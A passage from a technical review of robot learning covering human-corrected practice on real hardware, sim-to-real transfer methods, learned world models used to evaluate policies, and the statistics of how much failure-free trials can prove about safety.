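Marking every correction as positive assumes that the operator knows what to do and can do it. This is reasonable when one person guides a simple arm with a 3D mouse. *ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG, describes how the assumption fails on a humanoid with dexterous hands. A supervisor pauses the robot when it is close to failing. An operator in a motion-capture suit and a VR headset then copies the robot's posture as closely as possible before taking control. The two bodies never match exactly, and the operator can't feel what the robot's hands are touching. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back at first.

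A policy trained to copy these takeovers learned to hesitate as well. In the XPENG tests, human-gated DAgger did worse than the original policy on both tasks, putting bread in a toaster and wiping a whiteboard. Zhao and colleagues also found that DAgger lowered the success rate on a simple robot task, plugging in a phone charger, from 90% to 63%. Training on corrections can thus make a policy worse, at least when it was already good.

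*ROVE* divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery stage. It places a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, so the learner treats the operator's fumbling as part of the failure. Its value function is deliberately optimistic, giving more weight to outcomes that beat its prediction than to those that fall short. Suppose half of all attempts from some position end at 0 and half at −500. The average is −250, but a value function that weights better-than-predicted outcomes nine times as heavily as worse ones settles at −50. This helps the robot learn that recovery is possible. The same optimism would badly underestimate danger, and the safe exploration methods described earlier estimate costs pessimistically instead.

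Over three rounds of practice, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task (20 test trials) and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task (30 test trials). These gains are large enough to take seriously, but the evidence on exactly where to put the penalty is much weaker, since moving it to the start of the takeover changed the result by three trials out of 20.

BEE uses corrections in another way. A frozen vision-language-action model proposes an action, and a small network predicts how a human would correct it and how much human corrections vary for each joint. The new policy may pursue reward only while its action a stays close to the predicted correction â:

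$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a_i-\hat a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\le\varepsilon$$

D is the number of values that make up the action, σ_i is the predicted spread of human corrections in the i-th value, and ε is a fixed limit. The idea is that people's corrections vary less where precision matters more. On the phone-charging task, the most variable joint had about three times the spread of the most consistent one, so the same deviation counts about nine times as much at the most consistent joint.

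On three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE averaged 91% success, against 57.5% for a close competitor that used corrections without assessing their reliability. However, BEE started from a model already trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task. BEE's constraint resembles a constrained Markov decision process mathematically, but it limits disagreement with the operator and does not measure harm. The policy also kept exceeding that limit in some situations throughout training.

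### The operator's time

While a robot practises, a person has to label outcomes, put the objects back, and watch for trouble. In HIL-SERL, someone reset the scene by hand after every attempt on five of the tasks, including throughout the six hours of practice on the timing belt. For the espresso task, Amin and colleagues collected 414 episodes without corrections and 429 with them. On BEE's cloth task, the operator controlled the robot for 65% of the training steps.

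Supervising a robot's practice can still take less human time than recording more demonstrations. Iavorskaia and colleagues needed about an hour to record 100 demonstrations of the cable task, and the policy cloned from them succeeded 92% of the time with three cameras. Res-HIL reached the same 92% with 20 demonstrations, which would take about 12 minutes to record at that pace, and another 10 minutes of supervised practice.

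Deng and colleagues argue that most of the human effort goes into correcting attempts that are safe but make no progress, such as a gripper that keeps nudging a tube beside its hole. They did not measure this, but it fits their results. Their system, UniIntervene, estimates how close the robot is to success and adds up how far its recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. If the robot stalls for long enough, the system finds a similar situation from earlier practice and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it. On five tasks, this cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, while success rose from 81% to 88%. A rival method that predicts failures cut human control only to 24.6%.

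The claim is about labour and shouldn't be read as one about risk. Suppose an operator takes over 100 times, 90 because the robot is stuck and 10 because it is about to break something. A system that handles 57 of the cases where it is stuck by itself cuts takeovers by 57%, but all 10 dangerous moments remain. Someone still has to watch for them, with less to do in between.

### Damage, near misses and the tasks nobody tries

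Most of these studies report success, speed and often the rate of human takeovers, but very little about broken parts, excessive force or near misses. Luo and colleagues note that a computer started up after their robot had assembled the motherboard, and they take this as a sign that training had not damaged the components. The startup is a good sign for the parts in that computer, but a count of all parts damaged during training would be better evidence.

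The takeover rate is the closest thing to a record of near misses, but it counts harmless stalls together with dangerous movements. The training signals don't separate them either. In RECAP, a robot that drops the coffee holder receives the same penalty as one that runs out of time. Res-HIL penalises the three actions before a takeover, but only for the first two takeovers in an episode. These penalties total about 0.2 points, compared with a reward of 10 for a success. They were enough to speed up learning, but a policy that needs two takeovers and then succeeds still receives nearly the full reward.

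In the retest of HIL-SERL, the robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge first, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL got the lid in on every trial, but followed this rule in 84% of them and forced the lid in the rest. Its successful runs took about 2 seconds, compared with 6 for Res-HIL, which always followed the rule. An evaluation that checked only whether the lid was in, and how quickly, would therefore have favored HIL-SERL despite the forced insertions.

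Human correction also works less well as robots speed up. HIL-SERL's operators gave no corrections during the Jenga task because the robot's whip moves too fast for anyone to step in. Amin and colleagues used no corrections when their robots practised folding T-shirts, and they say corrections become hard to give as a robot approaches the speed of an expert operator. When a robot moves too fast for an operator to correct it, the operator probably can't prevent an accident either.

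Practising on real hardware under human correction suits tasks where failure does little harm. If each of the 320 or more attempts at inserting a memory card had a 1% chance of ruining the card, the chance of ruining at least one would be about 96%. A laboratory can buy another card, but it can't accept the same odds for a robot that lifts a patient out of bed or carries a pan of hot oil past a child. Where even one early failure is unacceptable, the robot has to make its first mistakes somewhere other than on the real task. The pause before a human takes over also requires a robot that can safely hold still, which a humanoid in mid-step can't do. The XPENG team left walking tasks, and the safety of intervening in them, to future work.

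## What can an imperfect simulator still teach?

Even in a simulator with the wrong physics, a robot can make its first mistakes without damaging real hardware. But it is hard to know which of the things it learns there will work on the real machine. Each of the usual training methods relies on a different guess about how the simulator is wrong.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Parameter fitting, also called system identification, assumes that the simulator's equations are right and only some of the numbers are wrong. Engineers record the robot's movements, run the same policy in the simulator, and adjust friction, mass or delay until the simulated movements match the recorded ones.

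A tiny difference in a legged robot's first step soon puts the simulated robot in a very different position from the real one, so comparing the two moment by moment is of little use. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, therefore compare the measurements without regard to when they occurred. For each joint, they sort the real and the simulated angles, pair them in that order, and average the differences. If the real angles are 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the simulated ones are 33, 12 and 21, the sorted pairs differ by 2, 1 and 3 degrees, or 2 on average. They do the same for joint speeds and commands, and an automatic search then adjusts the simulator to reduce the total difference.

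They tried this on a model of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with a second simulator standing in for reality. When the two simulators differed only in the friction and inertia of the joints, the search recovered five of the six values to within 5% and the sixth to within 16%. Retraining with these values worked about as well as training in the second simulator directly. Then they added a spring to one leg joint of the robot in the second simulator. Adjusting friction and inertia can't reproduce the effect of a spring, and the policies retrained after this fit walked far worse than the original policy, which was trained without any fitting.

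### Covering a range

Domain randomisation doesn't require the right numbers, only a range that contains them. The policy practises in many versions of the simulator, each with its own friction, masses and delays. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\big]$$

where ξ is one set of physical conditions, p is the distribution that the engineers draw it from, and J is the expected return under those conditions.

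Suppose a robot has to carry a mug two metres on a flat tray, as fast as it can, speeding up for the first half and braking for the second. The mug slides if the acceleration exceeds μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The fastest safe trip takes

$$t=2\sqrt{\frac{2\text{ m}}{\mu g}}$$

If letting the mug slide is penalized far more than losing a second, the best policy accelerates only as hard as the lowest friction in its training range allows.

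| Friction in training | Acceleration (m/s²) | Time for the trip | On the real tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 only | 3.9 | 1.4 s | Mug slides |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 s | Mug stays |
| 0.05 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 4.0 s | Mug stays |

Randomisation protects the mug but makes the robot slower on every trip. With the widest range, the robot takes more than twice as long as the real friction would require.

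Suppose the real mug is filled with water to half a centimetre below the rim, while the simulated mug is still a solid block. When the real mug accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the water surface tilts to a slope of about 0.2. In a mug 8 cm wide, the water rises 0.8 cm at one edge and spills. The policy still succeeds in simulation at every friction from 0.2 to 0.6, because a solid block can't spill. The slowest policy would have kept the water in, but only by luck, since the simulation never tested for spilling.

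A policy with memory can recover some of the lost speed by inferring the friction from how the mug responds. Dao and Fern point out that such policies in effect pick the best match from the conditions they trained on, so memory doesn't help with the water.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, saw the same failure on TOCABI, a humanoid that weighs about 100 kg. They randomised friction, masses and motor properties in training, then tested three trained policies in a different simulator. The policies were commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second but averaged only 0.42, even under normal conditions. When the team made the joints springy, which no training run had included, the average dropped to zero. On the real robot, policies trained with ordinary randomisation could walk on an uneven, slippery laboratory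 floor, but all of them fell on a gym mat 6 cm thick.

Their alternative randomises whole functions instead of single numbers. In each practice run, a new, untrained neural network with random weights turns the robot's current state into extra joint torques of up to 50 newton-metres. The network is small. Policies that had practised against these disturbances still moved at 0.36 metres per second with springy joints, and all of them crossed the real mat. The method assumes only that the simulator's error acts like an extra force that depends on the robot's state, which covers much more than errors in a list of frictions and masses. It still wouldn't add the water missing from the simulated mug.

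Wide ranges reduce performance, so *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends fitting first and then randomising only what remains uncertain. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies methods that combine the two steps by fitting the range itself to logged data. This suits cases like the block that may be heavy or may sit on a rough table. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that training can cover all the combinations that fit the recording.

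Engineers also have to choose what to vary. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height improved real-world success most, while varying backgrounds and lighting alone added little. To train AI agents that call tools, Zhou and colleagues use records with garbled text, temporary server errors and decoy tools.

### Learning a correction

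If the equations leave something out, a neural network can learn the missing part from real recordings. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this for the Unitree G1 humanoid. They first trained policies in simulation to copy human movements from video, such as kicks and jumps, and ran them on the real robot. Replaying the recorded commands in the simulator sent the simulated robot somewhere else, so they trained a network Δ to adjust each command until the simulated robot followed the real one:

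$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, Δ learns to weaken the leg commands. The simulated robot then fails to jump, just like the real one, and the policy can practise with realistic legs. The team removes Δ before the policy returns to the real robot. (Res-HIL, described earlier, puts its correction on the policy and keeps it there.)

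After this retraining, the average position error of the real robot's body fell from 61 to 50 millimetres on a kick, and from 159 to 112 on a basketball celebration that the correction data hadn't included. During data collection, the fast movements overheated the joint motors, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded clips, so the team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints. Correcting a simulator for violent movements requires recording them on a real robot, which creates the risk that the simulator was supposed to remove.

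A network could also correct the simulator's output, the predicted next state. This kind of correction can represent any error, but it overfits easily. In one of the team's tests between two simulators, policies retrained with an output correction completed 67% of the hardest movements, while policies with the command correction and policies with no correction completed all of them. When only the command is adjusted, the simulator's mechanics still determine what happens next, including during contact, as *Contact-UAN* (2026) explains for a similar system. However, a command correction can imitate only errors that some command could have produced.

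*World Translation* (2026) points out that both kinds also assume that whatever the simulator lacks will show up in the robot's recent observations. A hot motor that responds sluggishly meets this condition, but a patch of oil one step ahead doesn't.

Dao and Fern's experiments show why flexibility isn't always an advantage. When the only errors were in friction and inertia, none of their learned corrections improved the policy and some made it worse, because the search had far more numbers to adjust than the six that mattered. With the spring, the learned corrections worked but fitting failed. They then tied a spring to a real Go2 and recorded 64 four-second walks, a little over four minutes in total. The original policy drifted more than two metres off course and couldn't walk to one side at all. After retraining with a learned torque correction, the worst drift was about 0.4 metres.

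### Mixing in real examples

Training on simulated and real data together, known as co-training, leaves the simulator as it is. The policy learns by behaviour cloning from both kinds of demonstration, with a weight α on the simulated ones:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{real}}$$

Training a policy on simulated examples plus a few real ones assumes that the simulated and real tasks have enough in common for the simulated examples to help, and that the real examples can teach the policy the rest.

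In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a robot arm and a humanoid on six tasks, such as moving objects from a counter to a sink. Policies trained on 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task succeeded 45.3% of the time on average. Adding thousands of simulated demonstrations raised this to 83.2%. Closing a cabinet door, which went from 10% to 100%, inflates the average gain. Without that task, the gain is still large, at about 27 percentage points.

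Success depended on α, the share of simulated data in training. For moving a cup, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, α = 0.99 worked best, which is close to pooling the data (1,000 out of 1,020 is 98%). The policy succeeded 95% of the time at that setting, but success dropped to as low as 60% at α = 0.999, presumably because real examples had become too rare. The simulator's camera view also had to roughly match the real one. With the simulator's default view, success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70%.

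The best co-trained policies can tell simulated images from real ones, and *Physical AI* notes that a modest visual difference between the two even helps. A policy that recognises which world it is in can act differently in each, so it doesn't have to handle a real cup as if it had simulated friction. Domain randomisation, by contrast, is meant to make reality look like one more simulation.

Inaccurate physics is probably a harder problem than inaccurate images. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes it as much harder, and *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) cites a study that agrees. But the latter also cites a study in which image quality mattered more than contact settings for vision-language-action models transferred directly from simulation to reality. This may be because those models had no real examples from which to learn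 what the real scene looks like.

Simulated demonstrations can also prepare a policy for reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a vision-language-action model trained only on real demonstrations learned almost nothing after three million steps of reinforcement learning in the simulator. It learned efficiently when it was also trained on simulated demonstrations first.

### SLAC: movements from simulation, tasks from reality

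*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) requires much less of the simulator. (This is a different Hu from the one behind *FabricBench*.) The robot, a Tiago, has two arms, a wheeled base and a movable head camera. It had to wipe marks off a whiteboard, do the same with an obstacle in the way, push rubbish across a table onto a tray, and sweep rubbish into a bag held in its other hand. Sponges and marker traces are very hard to simulate, so the team left them out. Each simulated scene contained little more than a whiteboard or a table and took less than 20 minutes to build.

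In the simulator, the robot learns a compact set of movements without being told what they are for. Its raw commands consist of 17 numbers, ten times a second. SLAC replaces them with a short code z that the robot picks once every five seconds. The code has five parts with four options each, which makes 1,024 combinations, and a network called the decoder turns the chosen code into motor commands. Each part zᵢ should control one feature sᵢ of the scene, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera, and leave the others alone. The decoder therefore trains to maximise

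$$\sum_i\Big[I(s_i;z_i)-\lambda\,I(s_{\text{others}};z_i)\Big]$$

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ is a small weight such as 0.1. In practice, a second network uses the base's final position to predict which option the robot picked. The decoder earns reward when the prediction is right, so its options must take the base to clearly different places. It loses a little reward if the option can also be predicted from the camera direction.

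A safety reward added to this score subtracts points for large commands, sudden changes of command, collisions and excessive force, with the same weights in both scenes. It sets no budget for them, whereas a constrained Markov decision process would.

The team then freezes the decoder, and the real robot learns which codes to pick from camera images and rewards. In fifty minutes of practice, the robot carries out 30,000 motor commands but makes only 600 choices of code. SLAC learns more from each choice by identifying which parts of the code affect each part of the reward. For example, whether the robot faces the mark may depend on the camera and base but not on how hard the hand presses, so SLAC doesn't use that part of the reward to adjust the pressing.

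The team ran ten trials per task after training. The policies trained in the simulator had an advantage because the team had built the actual tasks into it.

| Method | Wipe board | Wipe past obstacle | Push onto tray | Sweep into bag | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Simulator policy, used directly | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | not applicable |
| Simulator policy, trained further on the robot | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 130 |
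| Learning from scratch on the robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

SLAC had five unsafe events in 200 minutes of real practice. Four happened on the task with the obstacle, which was missing from the simulated whiteboard scene. This is consistent with the method, since the decoder can learn to avoid only the hazards that the simulator includes. The comparison with the policy used directly is weaker than it looks, because that policy had practised with randomised observations but apparently not with randomised physics.

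SafeMimic, described earlier, also used its simulator to learn what to avoid rather than how to do the task. Both systems rely on the part of a simulator that is easiest to get right, namely where things are and what the robot would bump into. SLAC is less precise as a result. It cannot do a task that needs a movement between two of the four options unless the decoder learns too, which the paper leaves to future work, along with automatic resets.

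### Why a drone is easier than a sponge

By 2023, drones trained in simulation had beaten human champions at racing, and Aljalbout and colleagues report that newer ones race from camera images. Walking also transfers well, as with TOCABI on its laboratory floor, and Gao and colleagues had a 1.35-metre-tall G1 robot leap forward more than a metre. Wiping and sweeping transferred badly by comparison. The policies that Hu and colleagues moved straight from the simulator succeeded in 8 of 40 trials.

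The difference lies largely in what the robot touches. A drone in flight touches only air, and thrust, gravity and drag change smoothly as it moves. If the real thrust is 5% weaker than the simulated thrust, a hovering drone starts to sink, but it drops only a tenth of a millimetre in the first fiftieth of a second, so its policy has plenty of time to add power. Walking involves contact, but mostly brief contact between a stiff foot and stiff ground. Joint sensors measure most of what matters, and if a foot lands two centimetres off, the next step can correct for it. TOCABI's ordinary policies also failed to transfer where the ground gave way, as on the gym mat.

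When a robot handles objects, success depends on contact, and a grip fails once friction falls below a threshold. A gripper that squeezes a plate just hard enough to hold it at a friction coefficient of 0.5 will drop it at 0.475, though this error is also only 5%. The robot's sensors miss much of what matters, and the robot can't undo some of its mistakes.

Simulation no longer clearly fails for cloth, as the T-shirt results mentioned at the start show. Slow folding on a table is forgiving, though, because friction holds the fabric still between movements. There are fewer results for liquids. The humanoid in the co-training study succeeded in 90% of its "pouring" trials, but it was pouring a ping-pong ball from a cup into a bowl.

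## Can a learned model of the world replace real robot tests?

Engineers can predict how water or cloth will behave without writing equations for it, by training a neural network on recordings of robots at work. The network learns to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next movement. This is a world model like the one inside SOOPER, except that it predicts video. Several teams now use such models mainly to test policies, because a real test occupies a robot and a person who puts the objects back after every attempt.

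### A test inside a predicted video

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole procedure. The policy receives a real photograph of a scene and an instruction, then chooses a movement. The world model predicts the images that the cameras would record next, the policy uses them to choose another movement, and the cycle repeats for 30 seconds. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then scores the attempt from one frame per second.

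This is a closed-loop test, because the policy reacts to the predicted images. In an open-loop test, the world model receives a list of movements chosen beforehand, and the policy never sees the predictions. If the movements come from a real run, an open-loop test can check the world model but can't replace the run.

Errors can come from the judge as well as the world model. In about 100 attempts that people also scored, GPT-4o's scores were on average one point higher than theirs on a scale from 0 to 5. It sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved.

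### Four measures of agreement

To check whether such a test works, researchers run several policies both in reality and in the world model, and compare the scores. They mostly use four measures, which *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines for success rates. Here s is a policy's real success rate, ŝ is its predicted success rate, and K is the number of policies.

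- Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line when one plots ŝ against s. It is 1 if they lie exactly on one, whatever its slope or height.
- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the two rankings.
- Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how much the ranking errors matter. For each policy, one finds the largest real gap to another policy that the model puts in the wrong order, and then averages these gaps:

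$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\neq i}\;|s_i-s_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(\hat s_i>\hat s_j)\neq(s_i>s_j)\big]$$

- Mean absolute error is the average of |ŝ − s|, in percentage points.

An invented example shows why the first alone is not enough. The second column gives the real success rates of four policies, and the other rates are predictions from two world models.

| Policy | Real | Model 1 | Model 2 |
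|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| B | 20% | 45% | 18% |
| C | 80% | 75% | 88% |
| D | 90% | 80% | 82% |

Model 1 has an r of 1 and ranks every policy correctly, but it is off by 17.5 points on average and makes a policy that nearly always fails look almost usable. Model 2 is off by only 5 points and has an r of 0.99, but it ranks the wrong policy first, which lowers ρ to 0.8 and raises the MMRV to 5 points. Anyone choosing a policy to deploy would care most about C and D, yet confusing their order hardly lowers r, because r depends mostly on the gap between the bad policies and the good ones.

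### What the strongest results compare

Jeon and colleagues trained their world model on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and compared its results with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials with the same type of robot. Eight policies made 4,186 attempts in the world model, starting from the first images of real RoboArena episodes. The correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989, and ρ was 0.970. The computation took about 100 hours on a single high-end processor. The same attempts would have taken 35 hours of motion on a real robot, excluding resets, so most of the saving is in human labour and in running many tests at once.

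The 0.989 is for the 0-to-5 progress score. For plain success rates, r was 0.901, and with only eight policies the usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.98. The progress score has the higher correlation partly because of how it treats the world model's own failures, which mostly happen at contact, when a grasped object may dissolve or change shape. If the model fails when the robot touches the right object, the attempt still gets 3 points, and if it fails later, the attempt gets 4. This is fairer to the policy than counting a failure, but it also means that a policy can score well by reaching for the right object, even if the model can't predict what happens next.

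Tu and colleagues tested six policies from the same leaderboard on 90 matched sessions each. They report an r of 0.983, a mean absolute error of 2.41 points and an MMRV of 0.2 points. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success. These are the best published figures here for actual success rates, but the test was open-loop, meaning that their model, HF-WM, received the first image and the policy's sequence of movements. If those movements come from the real session, as the matching suggests, they already contain clues to the outcome. For example, a robot that closes its gripper, goes back and closes it again has probably missed the first time.

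*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.877, from a test that was harder in some ways. The test compared 18 policies, with 20 real and 50 predicted attempts each, on tasks that included stacking blocks and folding a towel. Many of the policies differed only in the number and quality of the demonstrations they had learned from. Random variation between attempts also limits the correlation. If the true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, even a perfect world model would reach only about 0.93 on average with this many attempts. So 0.877 for 18 policies may be better evidence than 0.98 for six.

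A comparison with three policies and five real runs of each would show almost nothing. With three policies, two unrelated sets of scores have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. Five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 48%.

Some high correlations are between a world model and another simulator, not real robots. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates in its world model correlate with those in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator (r = 0.99). *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its world model with another simulator, RoboTwin.

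| Study | Compared with | Basis of the comparison | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Real robots | 8 policies, closed-loop | 0.989 for progress, 0.901 for success |
| Tu and colleagues | Real robots | 6 policies, open-loop | 0.983 |
| Yin and colleagues | Real robots | 18 policies, closed-loop | 0.877 |
| Li and colleagues | RoboTwin simulator | 4 policies in 24 combinations with tasks and settings, open-loop | 0.964 |
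| Davies and colleagues | LIBERO simulator | Success rates | 0.99 |

Matching a simulator shows that a network can learn a given set of physical rules from data. If those rules are wrong about friction or cloth, a network that reproduces them perfectly will make the same errors.

### Invented success

The most worrying error is when a world model generates a video in which the robot succeeds, although the same movements would fail in reality. For example, the gripper closes beside the cup, and the cup rises anyway. World models learn mostly from demonstrations, which contain few failures, so in nearly all the training videos a gripper that closes near a cup and moves up lifts the cup.

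Li and colleagues counted these errors in 240 episodes from RoboTwin, 144 of which had ended in failure. People watched the predicted videos without knowing which model had made them. Ctrl-World, an earlier world model, predicted success in 26 of the 144 failures, and DreamTrue did so in 12. DreamTrue's mean absolute error was also lower, at 7.1 points compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World. DreamTrue's training data included recordings from RoboTwin, which probably helped.

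DreamTrue was wrong about 23 episodes, or nearly one in ten. It showed 11 of the 96 real successes as failures and 12 real failures as successes. These errors almost cancelled out, so its average bias was only +0.4 points.

Yin and colleagues also saw invented success on a real robot's tasks, where it was the most common error of the models they had trained on human demonstrations. When they used such a model for reinforcement learning, the invented successes led the policy to learn movements that worked only in the predicted video, and its success rate on the real robot fell. A policy can exploit a learned simulator just as it can exploit a hand-written one, so a world model used to train a policy shouldn't be the only one used to test it.

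Ordinary measures of video quality can miss these problems. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people score long predicted episodes, assembled from 324,000 short segments, mainly on whether the outcome matched the real one. World models with steadier backgrounds tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.45). A model can keep the background perfectly steady by producing a still image and ignoring the robot's movements. Scores from a general-purpose AI model asked to judge the physical interaction were no help either (−0.11). A judge trained on human scores did much better, matching human scores exactly on 88% of more than 5,000 videos.

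### Why the errors grow

During a test, a world model has to continue from its own predictions instead of real images, so its errors build up like those of a cloned policy. Jeon and colleagues trained on clips of 45 frames, about three seconds, but a test lasts ten times as long. Ma and colleagues found that even when a model's first few seconds were convincing, the viewpoint often drifted or objects got mixed up with one another within 40 seconds.

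In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions make the model's prediction errors worse. If a predicted image shows the cup two centimetres too far left, the policy reaches too far left. The model then has to predict a movement it may never have seen in such a scene, so its next image is likely to be worse.

DAgger solves the corresponding problem for policies by having an expert label the right action after a mistake. No one can supply the correct image to follow a wrong one, because the wrong scene never existed. Jeon and colleagues therefore train the model to predict the real next frame from a frame containing a small prediction error of its own. This can teach the model the wrong effect of a command. If the predicted gripper is a centimetre too low and the real one then moves up a centimetre, the model learns that the command moves the gripper up two centimetres. To limit this, they mix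 in examples based only on real frames. Removing those examples made the wrist-camera predictions clearly worse. Davies and colleagues train on whole episodes of the model's own predictions and keep the first real image in its memory throughout. Their videos stay coherent for up to 105 seconds, though a coherent video can still show the wrong outcome.

### What training on failures and contact changes

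The most direct remedy is to record more failures. Yin and colleagues let a robot play unattended for up to eight hours at a time. A vision-language model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, such as sliding a carrot towards a bowl, and the π0.5 policy attempted them. The tasks were worded in varied and sometimes odd ways, which made the policy less predictable and produced more slips, collisions and missed grasps. Simple limits kept the arm within its workspace, and the robot was told to bring back objects that drifted towards the edge.

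A model trained on six hours of this play predicted successful grasps about as well as one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. On missed grasps, the play-trained model's images were about 18% closer to the real ones than the other model's, by a standard measure of visual similarity. More play improved it further, while more demonstrations helped little. Recordings of people playing freely with the objects by remote control were also varied, but they gave the worst policy evaluations of all, perhaps because people don't fail in the same ways as policies.

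Tu and colleagues and Li and colleagues avoid collecting real failures. They alter recorded movements, for instance by opening the gripper too early or shifting its path to one side, and have the model predict what follows. No real video exists for the altered movement, so another model scores the prediction for physical plausibility. In DreamTrue, this reduced the share of videos with an implausible interaction from 48% to 6% on 160 altered movements. (A competing model, GE-Sim 2.0, had 7.5%, a difference of two videos.)

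A video can look plausible without being accurate. If a gripper holds a wet glass by the rim, videos of the glass slipping and of it staying put may both look right. Only data about real glasses can show which outcome is more likely. Tu and colleagues also found that rewarding plausibility alone led to almost motionless scenes, because little can go wrong in them. They therefore added a reward for following the commanded movement.

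It is unclear how much the failure training contributed to their correlation of 0.983. They measured its separate effect on video quality and found a small improvement. Adding 83,000 recordings of human hands at work improved the match with real frames about ten times as much. This makes sense if the training data mainly lacked examples of how objects respond to touch, which human hands can supply as well as grippers.

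### Good policies and rare harm

World models are already useful for rejecting weak policies, such as those that reach for the wrong object, but choosing between two good policies is much harder. Suppose one policy fails 1% of the time and another 5%, and a world model makes errors at the rates Li and colleagues measured for DreamTrue. The model would show about 11% of successes as failures, so the first policy would appear to fail 12% of the time and the second 15%, hiding most of the fivefold difference between them. Thousands more predicted attempts would make both figures more precise, but they would help in choosing a policy only if the model's error rates were the same for both. A few well-chosen real trials can correct the predicted rates, as the next section explains.

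Correlation also can't show that a test works in places where nobody has run a robot. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to show a nuclear facility, a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and five other extreme settings. The policies' scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the method could be used to vet policies before deployment in such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, so the result shows that the new backgrounds barely changed the ranking. We would also expect that from a model that had learned nothing about dust, weightlessness or thick gloves.

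Rare harm is the hardest case. If no training video shows a glass shattering, the model has little basis for predicting when one will. Video also doesn't record force, so a gripper that presses a connector hard enough to bend its pins can look the same as one that presses gently. In the RoboWorld test, the judge receives one frame per second and could miss a brief collision. The scoring rules cover only progress on the task, so a policy that knocks over a glass while reaching for the right object can still get a full score.

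## How much can real trials prove, and how far can simulation stretch them?

Suppose a robot folds 30 shirts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent (one result tells us nothing about the next), the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰. That is about 55% for a robot that fails 2% of the time, and about 4% for one that fails 10% of the time. To find the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave plausible, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

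$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 30 trials the limit is 9.5%, so a robot that ruins nearly one shirt in ten could still pass. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean trials, and 0.1% takes 3,000. One failure among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular robot is within the limit, which also depends on how common robots within the limit were to begin with.

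Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. With one death along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Suppose the cars really are 20% safer than people. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common, and 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to match the human rate. (A later section looks at the record that driverless cars have built up since.)

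### When trials are not independent

Thirty trials may provide much less information than the formula assumes. Suppose the robot folds ten different shirts three times each, and whether it succeeds depends entirely on the shirt. The second and third attempts at each shirt then add no information, so the test effectively has ten trials, and the limit is 26% instead of 9.5%. Similarly, miles driven on dry roads in one city provide little evidence about driving in snow.

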